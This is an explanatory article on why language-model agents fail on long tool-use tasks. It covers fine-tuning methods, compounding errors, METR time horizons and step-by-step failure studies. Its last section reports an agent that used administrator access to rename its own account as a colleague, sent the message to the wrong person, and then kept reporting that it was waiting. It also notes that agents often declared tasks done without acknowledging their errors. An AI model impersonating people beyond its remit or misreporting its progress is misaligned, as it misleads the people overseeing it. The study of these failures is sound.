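# How prompted and fine-tuned language-model agents fail on long tool-use tasks

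## What are prompted and fine-tuned agents, and what counts as a failure?

A language-model agent is a system in which a large language model works through a task by repeatedly calling a tool, reading the result and choosing the next action. The model itself only produces text, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. A program around it turns some of that text into operations such as querying a database, editing a file or sending an email, and feeds the results back. A task can take anywhere from three or four rounds to hundreds. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a family of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, limits agents to 500 steps per task in its coding and search tests.

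The two main ways to build an agent for a particular job are prompting and fine-tuning. A prompted agent uses an existing model unchanged and steers it with written instructions and the surrounding program. A fine-tuned agent uses a model that has been trained further on records of agents at work. Both kinds fail on long tasks, and comparing how they fail requires knowing what each method changes and what counts as a failure.

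### A run, step by step

Suppose a clerk at an online shop asks an agent to refund Ms Duarte for a kettle that arrived broken and email her to confirm. The agent has five tools, for finding customers, listing orders, reading the shop's rules, issuing refunds and sending email. A run might go like this.

| Step | Thought | Action | Observation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | I need the customer's record. | `find_customer(name="Duarte")` | One match: C-218, with an email address |
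| 2 | Which order had the kettle? | `list_orders(customer="C-218")` | Order 6120: kettle, €35, delivered 14 months ago. Order 7731: kettle, €40, delivered last week |
| 3 | It must be the recent one. I should check the rule on damage. | `read_policy(topic="damaged goods")` | Full refund of the item price within 30 days of delivery |
| 4 | Order 7731 is within 30 days. | `issue_refund(order="7731", amount=40)` | Refund accepted |
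| 5 | Now the customer needs to know. | `send_email(to="C-218", text="...")` | Sent |
| 6 | Both parts are done. | Closing message to the clerk | None |

At step 3, the model's input contains the shop's instructions, the descriptions of the five tools, the clerk's request and everything in the first two rows. The model writes a thought and a call, then stops. The program runs the call, adds the result to the end of the text and sends the whole text back to the model for the next step. The complete record of a run is called its trajectory.

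*ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) introduced this format of thought, action and observation. The context at step $t$ is $c_t = (o_1, a_1, \ldots, o_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, o_t)$, where each $o$ is an observation and each $a$ an action. The model is a policy $\pi(a_t \mid c_t)$, a rule that gives a probability to every possible next action. *ReAct* also treats a thought as an action, one written in plain language that has no effect outside the context. For example, writing that 7731 is the recent order doesn't change any order, but it lengthens the context and so changes the probabilities of later actions. *Marathoner* (Zhang, Ou and colleagues, 2026) describes essentially the same loop for an agent meant to work for hours.

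Each call has to fit a tool schema, which is the set of names, parameters and format that the program accepts. If the schema has a field `order` and the model writes `order_number`, the call is malformed, even if the refund is sensible. Formats differ between model families. DeepSeek-V4 uses a format based on XML, a markup language, and its standard prompt includes an instruction to follow the listed names and parameters strictly.

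The surrounding program is the harness (many researchers say "scaffold"). *Harness Engineering* (2026), which compares the source code of eleven coding agents, uses the definition agent = model + harness and credits a series of articles from the software company LangChain with making it popular early in 2026. *What makes a harness a harness* (Macedo, 2026) has a stricter definition, under which a harness must supply, while the task is running, the loop itself, an interface to the tools, a way to manage what enters and leaves the model's input, and some control that works even when the model doesn't follow instructions. An evaluation harness, which runs a system against test tasks and grades it, is something different.

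Managing the input matters more as runs get longer. *Agents' Last Exam* (2026) describes a cycle in which the harness builds the input, calls the model, checks whether the output is a tool call or a final delivery, runs the tool, and measures the accumulated text. If the text exceeds a threshold, the harness compacts it before the next round. The kettle run would never get near the threshold, but in a run of three hundred steps, compaction might shorten or remove the line with Ms Duarte's order number.

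### Prompting

The builder of a prompted agent leaves the model's weights unchanged. Weights are the numbers, set by training, that determine what text the model produces. For the shop, the builder writes instructions (refund the item price, never the postage), describes the tools, and may include a few worked examples. Yao and colleagues used one to six examples, each a run written by a person, to steer PaLM-540B, a Google model with 540 billion weights.

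The builder also sets rules in the harness, such as a limit of fifty steps or no refund above €100 without a manager's approval. These rules are ordinary code and hold whatever the model writes, whereas an instruction in the prompt has effect only as far as the model follows it. When the shop adds a sixth tool, the builder adds a paragraph to the prompt and connects the tool to the harness. *Agentic Tool Use in Large Language Models*, a survey by Hu, Zhong and colleagues (2026), calls the approach "plug-and-play" and recommends it for quick prototypes and newly introduced tools.

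### Training on recorded runs

The builder of a fine-tuned agent changes the weights as well. Unless a study is described otherwise, the method is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model to reproduce the actions in example runs, token by token. Slinko, Zavidnyi and colleagues (2026), in *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning*, write out the loss, the quantity that training tries to make small. With slightly simpler symbols it is

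$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{\tau \in \mathcal{D}} \; \sum_{t} \; \sum_{j} \log p_\theta\left(a_{t,j} \mid \tau_{<t},\, a_{t,<j}\right)$$

$\theta$ stands for the weights, $\mathcal{D}$ for the collection of runs and $\tau$ for one run. The symbol $a_{t,j}$ is the $j$-th token of what the model wrote at step $t$, including both the thought and the call. Everything after the bar is the model's input, which consists of the instructions, the request, the earlier steps with their results, and the part of the current step already written. A recorded token adds about 0.01 to the loss if the model gives it a probability of 0.99, and about 3 if the probability is 0.05. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the total loss, which makes the recorded actions more likely in the recorded situations.

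The sum includes actions but not observations, which engineers call masking. Tool results stay in the input, so the model can still read them. At step 2 of the kettle run, training makes the model more likely to call `list_orders(customer="C-218")`, using the identifier that the first call returned. The list of orders that comes back adds nothing to the loss.

The reason is that a working agent never has to write tool results, which come from the shop's database. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, says that a model trained to write them learns to hallucinate them. It might, for example, make up an order list instead of waiting for the real one. Tool results account for most of the text in a collection of agent runs. *AgentMath* (2025), which covers agents that solve mathematics by running code, adds that a model should learn to reason and write code without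 memorising what the interpreter prints. Early work did not use the mask. Yao and colleagues fine-tuned smaller PaLM models on 3,000 correct runs to produce observations as well as thoughts and actions.

*ACC* (2026) criticizes masking on the grounds that the usual loss supervises only the local choice of the next tool and the final answer, so the model never learns to combine evidence scattered over many steps. "Never" seems too strong, because the model has to use the reply from step 2 to predict the refund call at step 4, with its order number and amount. The reply therefore shapes the weights indirectly, through the actions that follow it. *ACC* allows for this indirect route, but it is reasonable to question how much a model can learn through it.

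Writing thousands of runs by hand is slow, so builders usually have a stronger model, the teacher, attempt the tasks and then train a smaller model, the student, on its runs. In *FireAct*, Chen, Shu and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 answer questions with a search tool, converted its successful runs to the ReAct format and trained smaller models on them. Those models no longer needed worked examples in their prompts.

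Teachers also fail, so most builders use rejection sampling, in which a checker examines the outcome of each run and only runs that pass go into training. Zhang and colleagues made tasks out of changes that programmers had contributed to public software projects. They ran Kimi K3 on these tasks in three harnesses and kept a run only if every test of the software passed. For part of the data in *Davinci-Tool*, Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) let an agent explore a system, then wrote a request to fit what the agent had achieved. They then reset the system and collected a fresh run on that request, using a guide drawn from the exploration to help the teacher. They do not show the guide to the student. Their teacher was DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and their main student was a model with 30 billion weights. The 30,395 runs in the final collection average 6.26 tool calls, about the length of the kettle run.

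How much the filter removes depends on the tasks and the teacher. In *Fisher-R1* (2026), it kept 3,851 of the 4,611 runs in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 carried out statistical analyses, removing about 16 per cent. Slinko and colleagues report that filtering removed about 61 per cent of the runs for SWE-smith, a large collection of software-repair runs.

An outcome check doesn't examine the steps in between. If the teacher opens the wrong customer's record, backs out and then makes the right refund, the run passes, and the detour counts in the student's training loss like every other step. Some recipes also filter runs by their steps. *RubricEM* (2026) drops runs with two or more tool errors in a row but keeps those where a single error precedes a successful recovery, in the hope that the student will learn to cope with errors. With or without such filtering, the student learns by imitation in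 situations the teacher reached, which may not include those the student's own actions will lead to. Researchers call this gap covariate shift.

Reinforcement learning (RL) is a third option. The model makes its own attempts at a task, a reward marks the good results, and training makes the actions in the better attempts more likely. In the kettle example, the reward might be 1 if the shop's records end up with a €40 refund on order 7731 and Ms Duarte has received her email, and 0 otherwise, whatever steps the model took. *Rufus-Air* (2026) teaches general tool use this way, with tasks from 1,000 synthetic environments and a checking program for each task as the only source of reward. Builders often combine SFT and RL. *EnvFactory* (2026) describes a rough division between them, in which SFT teaches call formats and interaction patterns while RL teaches tool use by trial and error. Zhang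 and colleagues also combine them, fine-tuning on the teacher's runs first and then using RL.

### A difference of degree

Prompted agents have been trained too, and fine-tuned agents still need a prompt. Every training example in Yuan and colleagues' collection includes the user's task and the available tools, and the finished agent needs both in its input, as any agent does. Chen and colleagues removed only the worked examples from the prompt.

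The models that people prompt in 2026 have already had a lot of training in tool use. In 2023, Chen and colleagues wrote that existing models had not been developed for agent work. DeepSeek, by contrast, reports that for its 2026 models it trained specialist models by fine-tuning and RL, merged more than ten of them into one, and built a platform for training and testing agents that runs hundreds of thousands of sandboxes (isolated machines in which an agent can act) at once. *MidTool* (2026) teaches tool use to 4- and 8-billion-weight models in a stage before fine-tuning. A company that prompts a current general model has a prompted agent by the usual definition, though the model probably made far more tool calls in training than the company could ever record.

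An agent is called prompted if its last builder changed only the text and code around the model, and fine-tuned if the builder changed the weights too. Neither label describes what the model could do beforehand. Comparisons can therefore mislead, because studies of failure mostly use large general models with prompts, while studies of fine-tuning mostly use small open ones. A gap between two such results may come from the model's size, the year of the test, or the model's earlier training. Hu and colleagues sort the field into prompting, supervised learning and reward-driven learning, but they expect working systems to combine all three.

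### Fault, error and failure

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) gives "fault", "error" and "failure" stricter meanings than they have in ordinary speech, taken from the engineering of dependable computers. A fault is a candidate cause of an error. An error is a deviation in state, either in the agent's own context or in the systems it acts on. A failure is a violation of what the task specified.

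In a second version of the kettle task, the only change is that the model writes at step 3 that the broken kettle is the one in order 6120. This wrong choice is the fault. The error is the resulting context, in which the wrong order is recorded as settled and later steps build on it. If the agent then refunds €35 on order 6120, that is a failure. But the rule returned at step 3 allows refunds only within 30 days of delivery, and order 6120 is fourteen months old. An agent that notices the conflict can return to order 7731 and finish the task. Completing a task after making a mistake in it is called recovery.

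The first mistake is the earliest wrong step in a run, here step 3. The damage appears at step 4 at the earliest, and the clerk may learn of it only when Ms Duarte writes back. Some faults come from outside the model, for example if the order database returns old data or the harness cuts a reply short.

Whether a run has failed also depends on how the task is specified. Wang and colleagues describe a task as $S = (G, I, \mathcal{A}, B)$, where $G$ is the outcome that must hold at the end, $I$ is the set of conditions that must hold throughout, $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of permitted actions, and $B$ is the budget. Task completion requires only $G$, which is roughly what Zhang and colleagues' software tests measure. Policy-compliant completion also requires that every action belong to $\mathcal{A}$ and that the conditions in $I$ hold. An agent that refunds the right kettle but reads another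 customer's private messages has completed the task but failed by the stricter standard. An agent that stops and hands the case to a manager without issuing a refund has terminated safely if the specification permits this.

Length also needs a careful definition. Wang and colleagues call a task long-horizon if success depends on tracking state over many rounds, respecting dependencies, or recovering from problems. No single count measures all of this. In one run they discuss, the agent took 98 actions over 22 minutes but made only two external changes, renaming a user account and sending a message to the wrong person. They also distinguish the horizon a task requires from the horizon of an actual run, since repeated failures can turn a task of twenty operations into eighty. The kettle task requires five calls. An agent that misnames a parameter three times and rereads the policy twice will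 make ten, and the extra calls reflect its trouble more than the difficulty of the refund. If longer runs contain more failures, this may be partly because failures make runs longer.

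## Why do agents fail more often on longer tasks?

*The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) measures a task's length by the smallest number of actions an ideal agent would need, so that extra steps caused by failures don't count. In one example, finding and buying a pair of headphones takes eight actions. The study lengthens tasks by inserting steps that no agent can skip or by joining several short tasks into one. Across more than 3,100 runs, agents built on GPT-5 variants and Claude models did worse as the required number of actions rose. How many actions they could handle depended heavily on the kind of work. An agent controlling a simulated robot might move one cube reliably but fail completely at three moves in a row, while web agents could handle similar numbers of steps.

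Task length itself therefore causes some failures. It is less clear whether agents get worse as a task goes on or just have more chances to make a mistake.

### More steps, more chances

An agent can fail more often on longer tasks even if it is as reliable at the last step as at the first. Suppose each step succeeds with probability $p$, independently of earlier steps, and a single error ruins the task. Then a task of $n$ steps succeeds with probability $p^n$. At $p = 0.99$, an agent completes the five calls of the kettle refund 95 per cent of the time, a 50-step task 61 per cent of the time and a 300-step task 5 per cent of the time.

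Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the formula round to find the length at which success drops to a chosen rate $s$. Setting $p^n = s$ and taking logarithms gives

$$H_s = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

| Errors per step | Share of errors repaired | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 80% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | none | 69 | 22 |
| 0.1% | none | 693 | 223 |
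| 1% | 30% (hypothetical) | 99 | 32 |
| 1% | 80% (hypothetical) | 346 | 111 |

Cutting an agent's error rate tenfold lets it handle tasks about ten times longer. Requiring a higher success rate sharply shortens the tasks it can handle. An agent that errs once in a hundred steps can complete a 69-step task about half the time, but it can manage only 22 steps if it must succeed 80 per cent of the time, and one step if it must succeed 99 per cent of the time. Sinha and colleagues conclude that single-step tests understate progress. Raising the per-step success rate $p$ from 0.99 to 0.995 looks negligible on such a test, but it doubles the length of task the agent can complete half the time, from 69 steps to 138.

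In the last two rows of the table, not every error is fatal. The kettle agent that picked the wrong order, for example, could still notice that the 30-day rule excluded it. If an agent repairs a share $r$ of its errors before they do damage, the chance that a step causes lasting harm falls from $1-p$ to $(1-p)(1-r)$. With a 1 per cent error rate, that is 0.7 per cent when the agent repairs 30 per cent of its errors and 0.2 per cent when it repairs 80 per cent. Both rows are optimistic because they leave out the extra steps a repair takes, which can also go wrong.

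### Does the risk per step stay the same?

Sinha and colleagues tested the assumption of a constant $p$ with a simple task. The model's input includes a dictionary that pairs common five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. On each turn, the model receives one word, looks up its number, adds it to a running total and reports the new total. Because the model is given both the knowledge and the plan it needs, any error is a failure of execution.

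The experiment used two families of open models, Qwen3 (4 to 32 billion weights) and Gemma3 (4 to 27 billion), which were prompted with worked examples and answered without written reasoning. All but the smallest model in each family were nearly perfect on the first turn. Yet even for the best model, Qwen3-32B, the chance of having made no errors fell below 50 per cent within 15 turns. At a constant 99 per cent accuracy per turn, it would not have fallen below 50 per cent until turn 69.

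Models failed more often on longer tasks partly because their accuracy on single turns fell as the task went on. A turn counts as correct if the model adds the right number to the running total, even if that total was already wrong, so the decline means that models made new mistakes more often.

Accuracy may fall on longer tasks because the input grows with every turn, and because it fills up with the model's own mistakes. To separate these effects, the researchers replaced the model's past answers with artificial ones, chose what share were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. Even with a fully correct history, accuracy was lower than on turn 1, which is the effect of length. Accuracy at turn 100 fell further as they raised the share of wrong answers, an effect they call self-conditioning. They think this happens because training teaches a model to continue a text in the most likely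 way, and a history full of errors makes another error more likely.

Model size helped with the first cause only. Larger models lasted for many more turns, and those with more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect at turn 100 when their history contained no errors, but their accuracy still fell as errors filled the history. "Thinking" models, which are trained with RL to reason at length before answering, behaved differently. Qwen3 with thinking switched on kept its accuracy at turn 100 even when every earlier answer was wrong. RL may have trained it to produce correct results more than likely continuations. Another possibility is that the set-up removed the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model started each turn fresh.

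Simpler remedies worked less well. Non-thinking models prompted to reason step by step were still more likely to make errors when their context contained earlier ones. When told to recheck earlier totals, Gemma3 improved at first but then ran out of context, while the Qwen3 thinking models often made mistakes while rechecking. Showing a model only its last few turns helped, but this task suits that remedy unusually well because the latest total contains everything the next turn needs.

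Thinking also increased how much a model could do in one turn. Without written reasoning, DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 couldn't reliably add up more than six words at once. With thinking, GPT-5 could add up 2,176 and Claude 4 Sonnet 432, at a required accuracy of 80 per cent. These models all date from 2025 or earlier.

It is harder to say how much of this carries over to agents with real tools. If an agent has misnamed a parameter three times, its context contains three malformed calls, and self-conditioning predicts that a fourth becomes more likely. Sinha and colleagues reviewed annotated agent failures and judged that something similar had happened in about 20 per cent of those on GAIA (research questions), 33 per cent on WebShop (a simulated shop) and 48 per cent on ALFWorld (household tasks in text). However, an agent may repeat a mistake because it saw the mistake in its context or because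 the original cause is still present. These judgments were based on finished runs, and only an experiment that changes the history can distinguish between the two explanations.

Sinha and colleagues also warn that fine-tuning for a particular task might change their results. It could weaken the effect or strengthen it. Training can remove the effect, as it has in thinking models, but an agent trained only on good runs has had little training on contexts full of its own errors. In the worst case for imitation learning, the expected number of errors grows with the square of the task's length.

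*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) provides a second test, on nine models that were mostly small or old by the time of the study. The $p^n$ curve fitted better than two alternatives in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. But within long runs, average accuracy per step fell from 0.58 in the first third to 0.44 in the last, so the curve can evidently fit well even when its assumption of constant accuracy per step is wrong.

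In one of Mittal's tasks, success fell faster than a constant $p$ predicts. The agent has to follow a hidden chain of links, calling a tool at each link to find the next. If $p$ is constant, doubling the number of links should square the success rate. Qwen2.5-72B succeeded 87 per cent of the time with 8 links, so it should have succeeded about 76 per cent of the time with 16, but it managed only 13 per cent. DeepSeek-V3 fell from 67 per cent to 27, where squaring predicts 45. The rates are all multiples of one-fifteenth, which suggests about 15 runs for each, so chance could explain DeepSeek-V3's gap but is unlikely to explain Qwen2.5-72B's.

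Mittal also shortened the history that models could see, and their success then fell faster as tasks got longer, the opposite of what Sinha and colleagues found. The results may differ because Mittal's shortening removed information the models needed. Mittal's tasks include tracking several account balances, which models can't do from the latest line alone.

*Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026), a survey of 27 papers, finds that failures compound nonlinearly with task length. This doesn't settle whether the per-step success rate $p$ stays constant, because the chance of completing all $n$ steps, $p^n$, is nonlinear in $n$ even when $p$ is constant.

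### Length in human time

Counting steps works for sums and chains but badly for programming, where one agent may write a file in a single action and another in twenty. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, use human time instead. The evaluation organisation METR has skilled people attempt each task and takes the geometric mean of their successful times as the task's length. Agents then attempt the same tasks, and METR fits a curve of success against the logarithm of length. An agent's 50 per cent time horizon is the task length at which its curve crosses 50 per cent, and the 80 per cent horizon is defined the same way. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* stresses that a horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long an agent can work alone. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster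 than people.

METR figures quoted in *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) give GPT-5, from August 2025, a time horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes at 50 per cent success and 25 minutes at 80 per cent. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6, from early 2026, a horizon of about 12 hours at 50 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval is wide because the test had few tasks that long and the model had nearly saturated it. In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the measurements in November, and the new version includes much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue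 on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

The human times are also uncertain. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis with different treatments of these times. Counting the failed human attempts raised horizons by 28 to 47 per cent, and a systematic error as large as the spread between people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3. The rate at which horizons double changed by less than 10 per cent. Horizons are therefore better for comparing models than for deciding how long a task to give one.

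Ordinary work may be even harder. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from METR's tasks with those that OpenAI and Google measured on their own internal work. At 80 per cent success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times longer than OpenAI's and 41 times longer than Google's.

### A half-life for agents

Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that the $p^n$ model also describes these curves, with minutes of human time in place of steps. In this model the agent has a constant hazard, meaning that its chance of failing in the next minute, given that it hasn't failed yet, is always the same. Its half-life $h$ is the task length at which it succeeds half the time, and it completes a task of length $t$ with probability $2^{-t/h}$. An agent with a 50 per cent chance of completing a one-hour task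 would have a 25 per cent chance of completing a two-hour task.

The model is appealing because it can predict an agent's horizon at any success rate from one number, the half-life, which is the 50 per cent horizon. The 80 per cent horizon should be about a third of the half-life, and the 99 per cent horizon about one sixty-ninth. An agent with a 12-hour half-life should therefore succeed 99 per cent of the time on tasks of about ten minutes. Ord called the evidence suggestive and offered the model partly as a baseline for measuring departures from it.

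Agents' success rates fall more gently with task length than they would under a constant hazard, meaning a fixed chance of failure per unit of time. A constant hazard would make the 50 per cent horizon, the task length at which an agent succeeds half the time, 3.1 times the 80 per cent horizon. Kwa and colleagues found ratios of 4 to 6, and GPT-5's figures give 5.5. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) recounts how later analysts fitted Weibull curves, $\exp\{-(t/s)^{\kappa}\}$, in which $\kappa = 1$ is a constant hazard and a smaller $\kappa$ is a falling one. Hamilton found values between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models, and about 0.37 for people. In February 2026 Ord abandoned the constant-hazard model and concluded that agents' hazard probably declines as a task goes on.

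That conclusion conflicts with self-conditioning, which makes later steps more likely to fail. Zhao shows that the horizon curve can't support the conclusion, because different tasks supply different points on the curve, and tasks of the same length can differ greatly in difficulty. For example, if an agent has a half-life of ten hours on half of all tasks and one hour on the other half, the hazard is constant within every task, but the combined success rate is 72 per cent at one hour, 56 at two, 41 at four and 29 at eight. The apparent risk of failure falls from 28 per cent in the first hour to an average of 8 per cent an hour between the fourth and the eighth, because by then nearly all the successes come from the easier tasks. Zhao proves that the usual curve, when its slope is shallow enough, fits a falling, constant or rising hazard within each task equally well.

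The same effect may explain why success declines so slowly in Mittal's projections. An average step reliability of 0.61 implies 2 per cent success after eight steps, but Mittal projects 42 per cent after eight steps and 24 per cent after a hundred. Averaging over models and tasks with very different reliability could produce this slower decline.

Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, estimated how difficult METR's 228 tasks were for 26 models, without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. Difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes, so it increased much less from 3 minutes to 30 than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. If these estimates are right, an extra minute of human time does not always add the same risk of failure, and a half-life at best summarizes a particular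 set of tasks.

### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

A horizon of two hours could mean that an agent has even odds on every two-hour task, or that it always solves half of them and never solves the rest. Repeated runs of the same task tell these apart, and there are two common ways to score them. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all $k$ succeed. For a single task with success probability $q$,

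$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-q)^k, \qquad \text{pass}^k = q^k$$

and a benchmark averages these over its tasks. With $q = 0.6$ and four attempts, pass@4 is 97 per cent and pass^4 is 13 per cent. Pass@4 suits a programmer who can run four attempts and keep whichever passes the tests. The shop needs pass^4, because each refund goes to a real customer and nobody sorts the good attempts from the bad.

An evaluator estimates pass^k as the share of all possible groups of k runs in which every run succeeds. If an agent succeeds in four runs out of six, both runs succeed in 6 of the 15 possible pairs, so the estimate of pass^2 is 40 per cent. Squaring the success rate would give 44 per cent, but this method slightly overestimates pass^2 on average.

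GPT-5's results fall between two extremes, a fixed outcome on each task and even odds on every task. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, METR found that it succeeded in every run on about a third, failed in every run on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it has even odds on each of the mixed tasks, its overall success rate is 50 per cent, its pass^4 (the chance of succeeding in all four runs) is 35 per cent, and its pass@4 (the chance of succeeding in at least one of four) is 65 per cent. Even odds on every task would give the same overall rate, but a pass^4 of 6 per cent and a pass@4 of 94 per cent.

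Other measurements from 2026 also suggest that outcomes depend heavily on the task. Zhao reports that Nguyen and Fithian found that all of a model's runs on a task had the same outcome in 83 per cent of cases, compared with about 60 per cent if runs were independent. Zhao also cites Merlet Echavarría's analysis of the horizon, or task length, at which four runs in a row succeed half the time. On average across models, this horizon was 2.33 times shorter than the ordinary one in METR's first data release and 2.39 times shorter in the second.

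These ratios bear on the half-life. If the hazard within each task is constant, an agent is as likely to succeed four times at a one-hour task as once at a four-hour task of the same kind, because both involve four hours at the same risk. This also holds for a mixture of easy and hard tasks, provided the mixture is the same at every length. The four-run horizon should then be a quarter of the ordinary one. If the hazard fell during a task, the four-run horizon would be shorter still, because the agent would have to get through the riskier early part four times. If the hazard rose, it would be longer than a quarter. The ratios of 2.33 and 2.39 are below four, which suggests a rising hazard.

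Zhao's own analysis uses pairs of runs, where possible from batches launched at different times, so that a shared technical fault isn't mistaken for consistency. For all five leading models in the older release, the 95 per cent interval lay entirely on the side of a rising hazard. The same was true of three of five models in the newer release, but of none of ten when Zhao used all pairs of runs and kept only tasks whose human times METR had measured rather than estimated. No model's interval lay entirely on the side of a falling hazard in any of the main analyses.

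There is therefore weak evidence that agents become less likely to fail as a run continues, and moderate evidence that they become more likely to fail. Zhao points out another possible explanation, that long tasks are harder for agents than human completion times suggest and agents don't deteriorate during the run. Deciding between these explanations requires testing agents on the same task at several lengths. The running-total experiment does this, but its task is far simpler than programming.

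METR's evaluations run general models in a harness, so all of these consistency figures describe prompted agents, with no fine-tuned agents for comparison. A useful comparison would run one base model many times on the same tasks, before and after fine-tuning, and report both scores. Training on recorded runs could make an agent's behaviour more uniform, which helps if that behaviour is right. On a task where the agent takes the same wrong action every time, pass^k stays at zero and pass@k falls to zero, so even a programmer who can pick the best of four attempts has no correct one to choose.

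## Where does a failed run first go wrong?

Success rates show how often agents fail on long tasks, but finding where a run went wrong means reading it step by step. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, by Wang and colleagues, does this for a public run from TheAgentCompany, a benchmark set in a simulated software company. The agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where a code repository was, then copy the repository and start a server. It had administrator access to the company chat and used it to rename its own account "Alex Turner". Then it sent its question, addressed to Alex, to a different colleague. For the remaining 81 turns, it reported that it was still waiting for a reply. When the run ended, the agent had copied nothing and its account was still renamed.

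Wang and colleagues trace the failure to the agent's decision to rename an account instead of searching the staff directory. Two tool results showed that something was wrong, but the agent acted on neither. A rule against waiting, the visible symptom, would have saved most of the 81 turns, but the agent still would not have found the repository.

One could also argue that the misdirected message was the decisive mistake, since undoing the rename alone would not have got the question to Alex. Which mistake counts as first depends on whether "first mistake" means the earliest deviation that contributed to the failure or the step whose correction would have prevented it. Wang and colleagues looked for the earliest deviation in 88 runs that other researchers had already labelled with the step to correct. The two labels matched in 40 runs. The earliest deviation came before the step to correct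 in 37 runs and after it in 11.

### Marking the first mistake

In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) analysed 2,518 runs step by step and released part of their labelled data as a benchmark called TRAVERSE. Of these runs, 1,851 came from Terminal-Bench, where agents complete tasks by typing commands; 565 from SWE-bench and its variants, where they repair real software; and 102 from BixBench, where they analyse biological data. The paper calls the Terminal-Bench tasks "computer use", but those agents never operate a mouse or a screen.

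The coding and terminal runs came from existing collections. One of these is from *CodeTracer* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2026), which started with 7,936 runs and kept 3,326. It dropped runs that timed out, had incomplete records or ran in a broken test environment, as well as successful runs of fewer than ten steps. Because these filters removed easy successes as well as timeouts, the collection's success rates are a poor guide to how often agents succeed in general.

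Rahman and colleagues count a step as a mistake if it meets three conditions. It must be a decision that changes something, it must be wrong on the evidence the agent had at the time, and it must lead away from a solution. Two people looked for the first such step in each run, and a third settled disagreements. The study measures their agreement with Cohen's kappa,

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

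where $p_o$ is the share of cases on which the labellers agreed and $p_e$ the share expected by chance. A kappa of 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The labellers reached 0.77 on whether a run contained a mistake and 0.73 on where it was. For the science runs, their screen also displayed suggestions from language models, which may have raised agreement there.

A language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, then sorted the 6,967 mistakes in the coding and terminal runs into types. It used 78 of the 88 types the researchers had prepared, grouped into ten families. A second Gemini model agreed with it reasonably well on the family ($\kappa = 0.66$) but poorly on the exact type ($\kappa = 0.30$), so the family labels are safer to rely on than the exact types.

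### After the first mistake

Rahman and colleagues sort the runs by outcome and by whether the labellers found a first mistake. They publish two of the four counts below, and the other two are calculated from their recovery rate.

| | Task solved | Task failed |
|---|---|---|
| First mistake found | 343 | about 780 |
| No first mistake found | about 805 | 588 |

Agents recovered from their first mistake in 30.5 per cent of the runs that had one. In 38.5 per cent, the agent's later reasoning never acknowledged the mistake, and in 72.6 per cent, the agent carried on with new actions or declared the task done. No recovery, no acknowledgement and carrying on occurred together in only 13.7 per cent of these runs, compared with about 19 per cent if the three were unrelated. Rahman and colleagues call this combination the "failure signature" of long tasks, but it is better read as a list of common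 problems than as the typical course of a failure.

The 588 failures without a first mistake are 43 per cent of all failures. Rahman and colleagues describe them as diffuse, with several weak decisions and no single clear mistake. In *Failure as a Process*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) found no such group on Terminal-Bench, and marked a decisive error in all 1,184 failed runs. The disagreement is probably due to method, because their labellers had to mark a decisive error in every failed run.

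Zhao and colleagues studied seven models in three harnesses and found that the decisive error in failed runs occurred at a median of about step 7. The median was about step 12 for the point after which they saw no recovery, and about step 16 for the first visible sign of trouble. The failed runs had a median length of 27 steps. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the labels, and two people then checked each failed run in full, with kappas between 0.78 and 0.94. Rahman and colleagues also found a median first mistake at step 7 in the Terminal-Bench part of TRAVERSE, but this is weak confirmation because the two studies used many of the same models and harnesses and may share runs.

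One of Zhao and colleagues' examples shows how long an early error can go unnoticed. GPT-5 had to build a website inside a code repository. At step 2, its command to enter the repository's folder failed without an error message, so the model assumed the command had worked and wrote every page in the wrong folder. The first sign of the error came at step 23, when the version-control program reported that the current folder wasn't in a repository.

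Mistakes also cluster. In Rahman and colleagues' coding runs, a step was wrong 3.0 per cent of the time after a correct step and 40.4 per cent of the time after a wrong one. In terminal runs the figures were 5.3 and 58.1 per cent. A step was therefore about 14 times as likely to be wrong after a wrong step in coding, and 11 times as likely in terminal work. This pattern has several possible causes, and the ratios don't show how much each contributes. Self-conditioning, the effect from the running-total experiment, would produce it, and so would a problem that persists, as when an agent in the wrong folder keeps writing files there. Hard tasks would add to it because they contribute many wrong steps close together.

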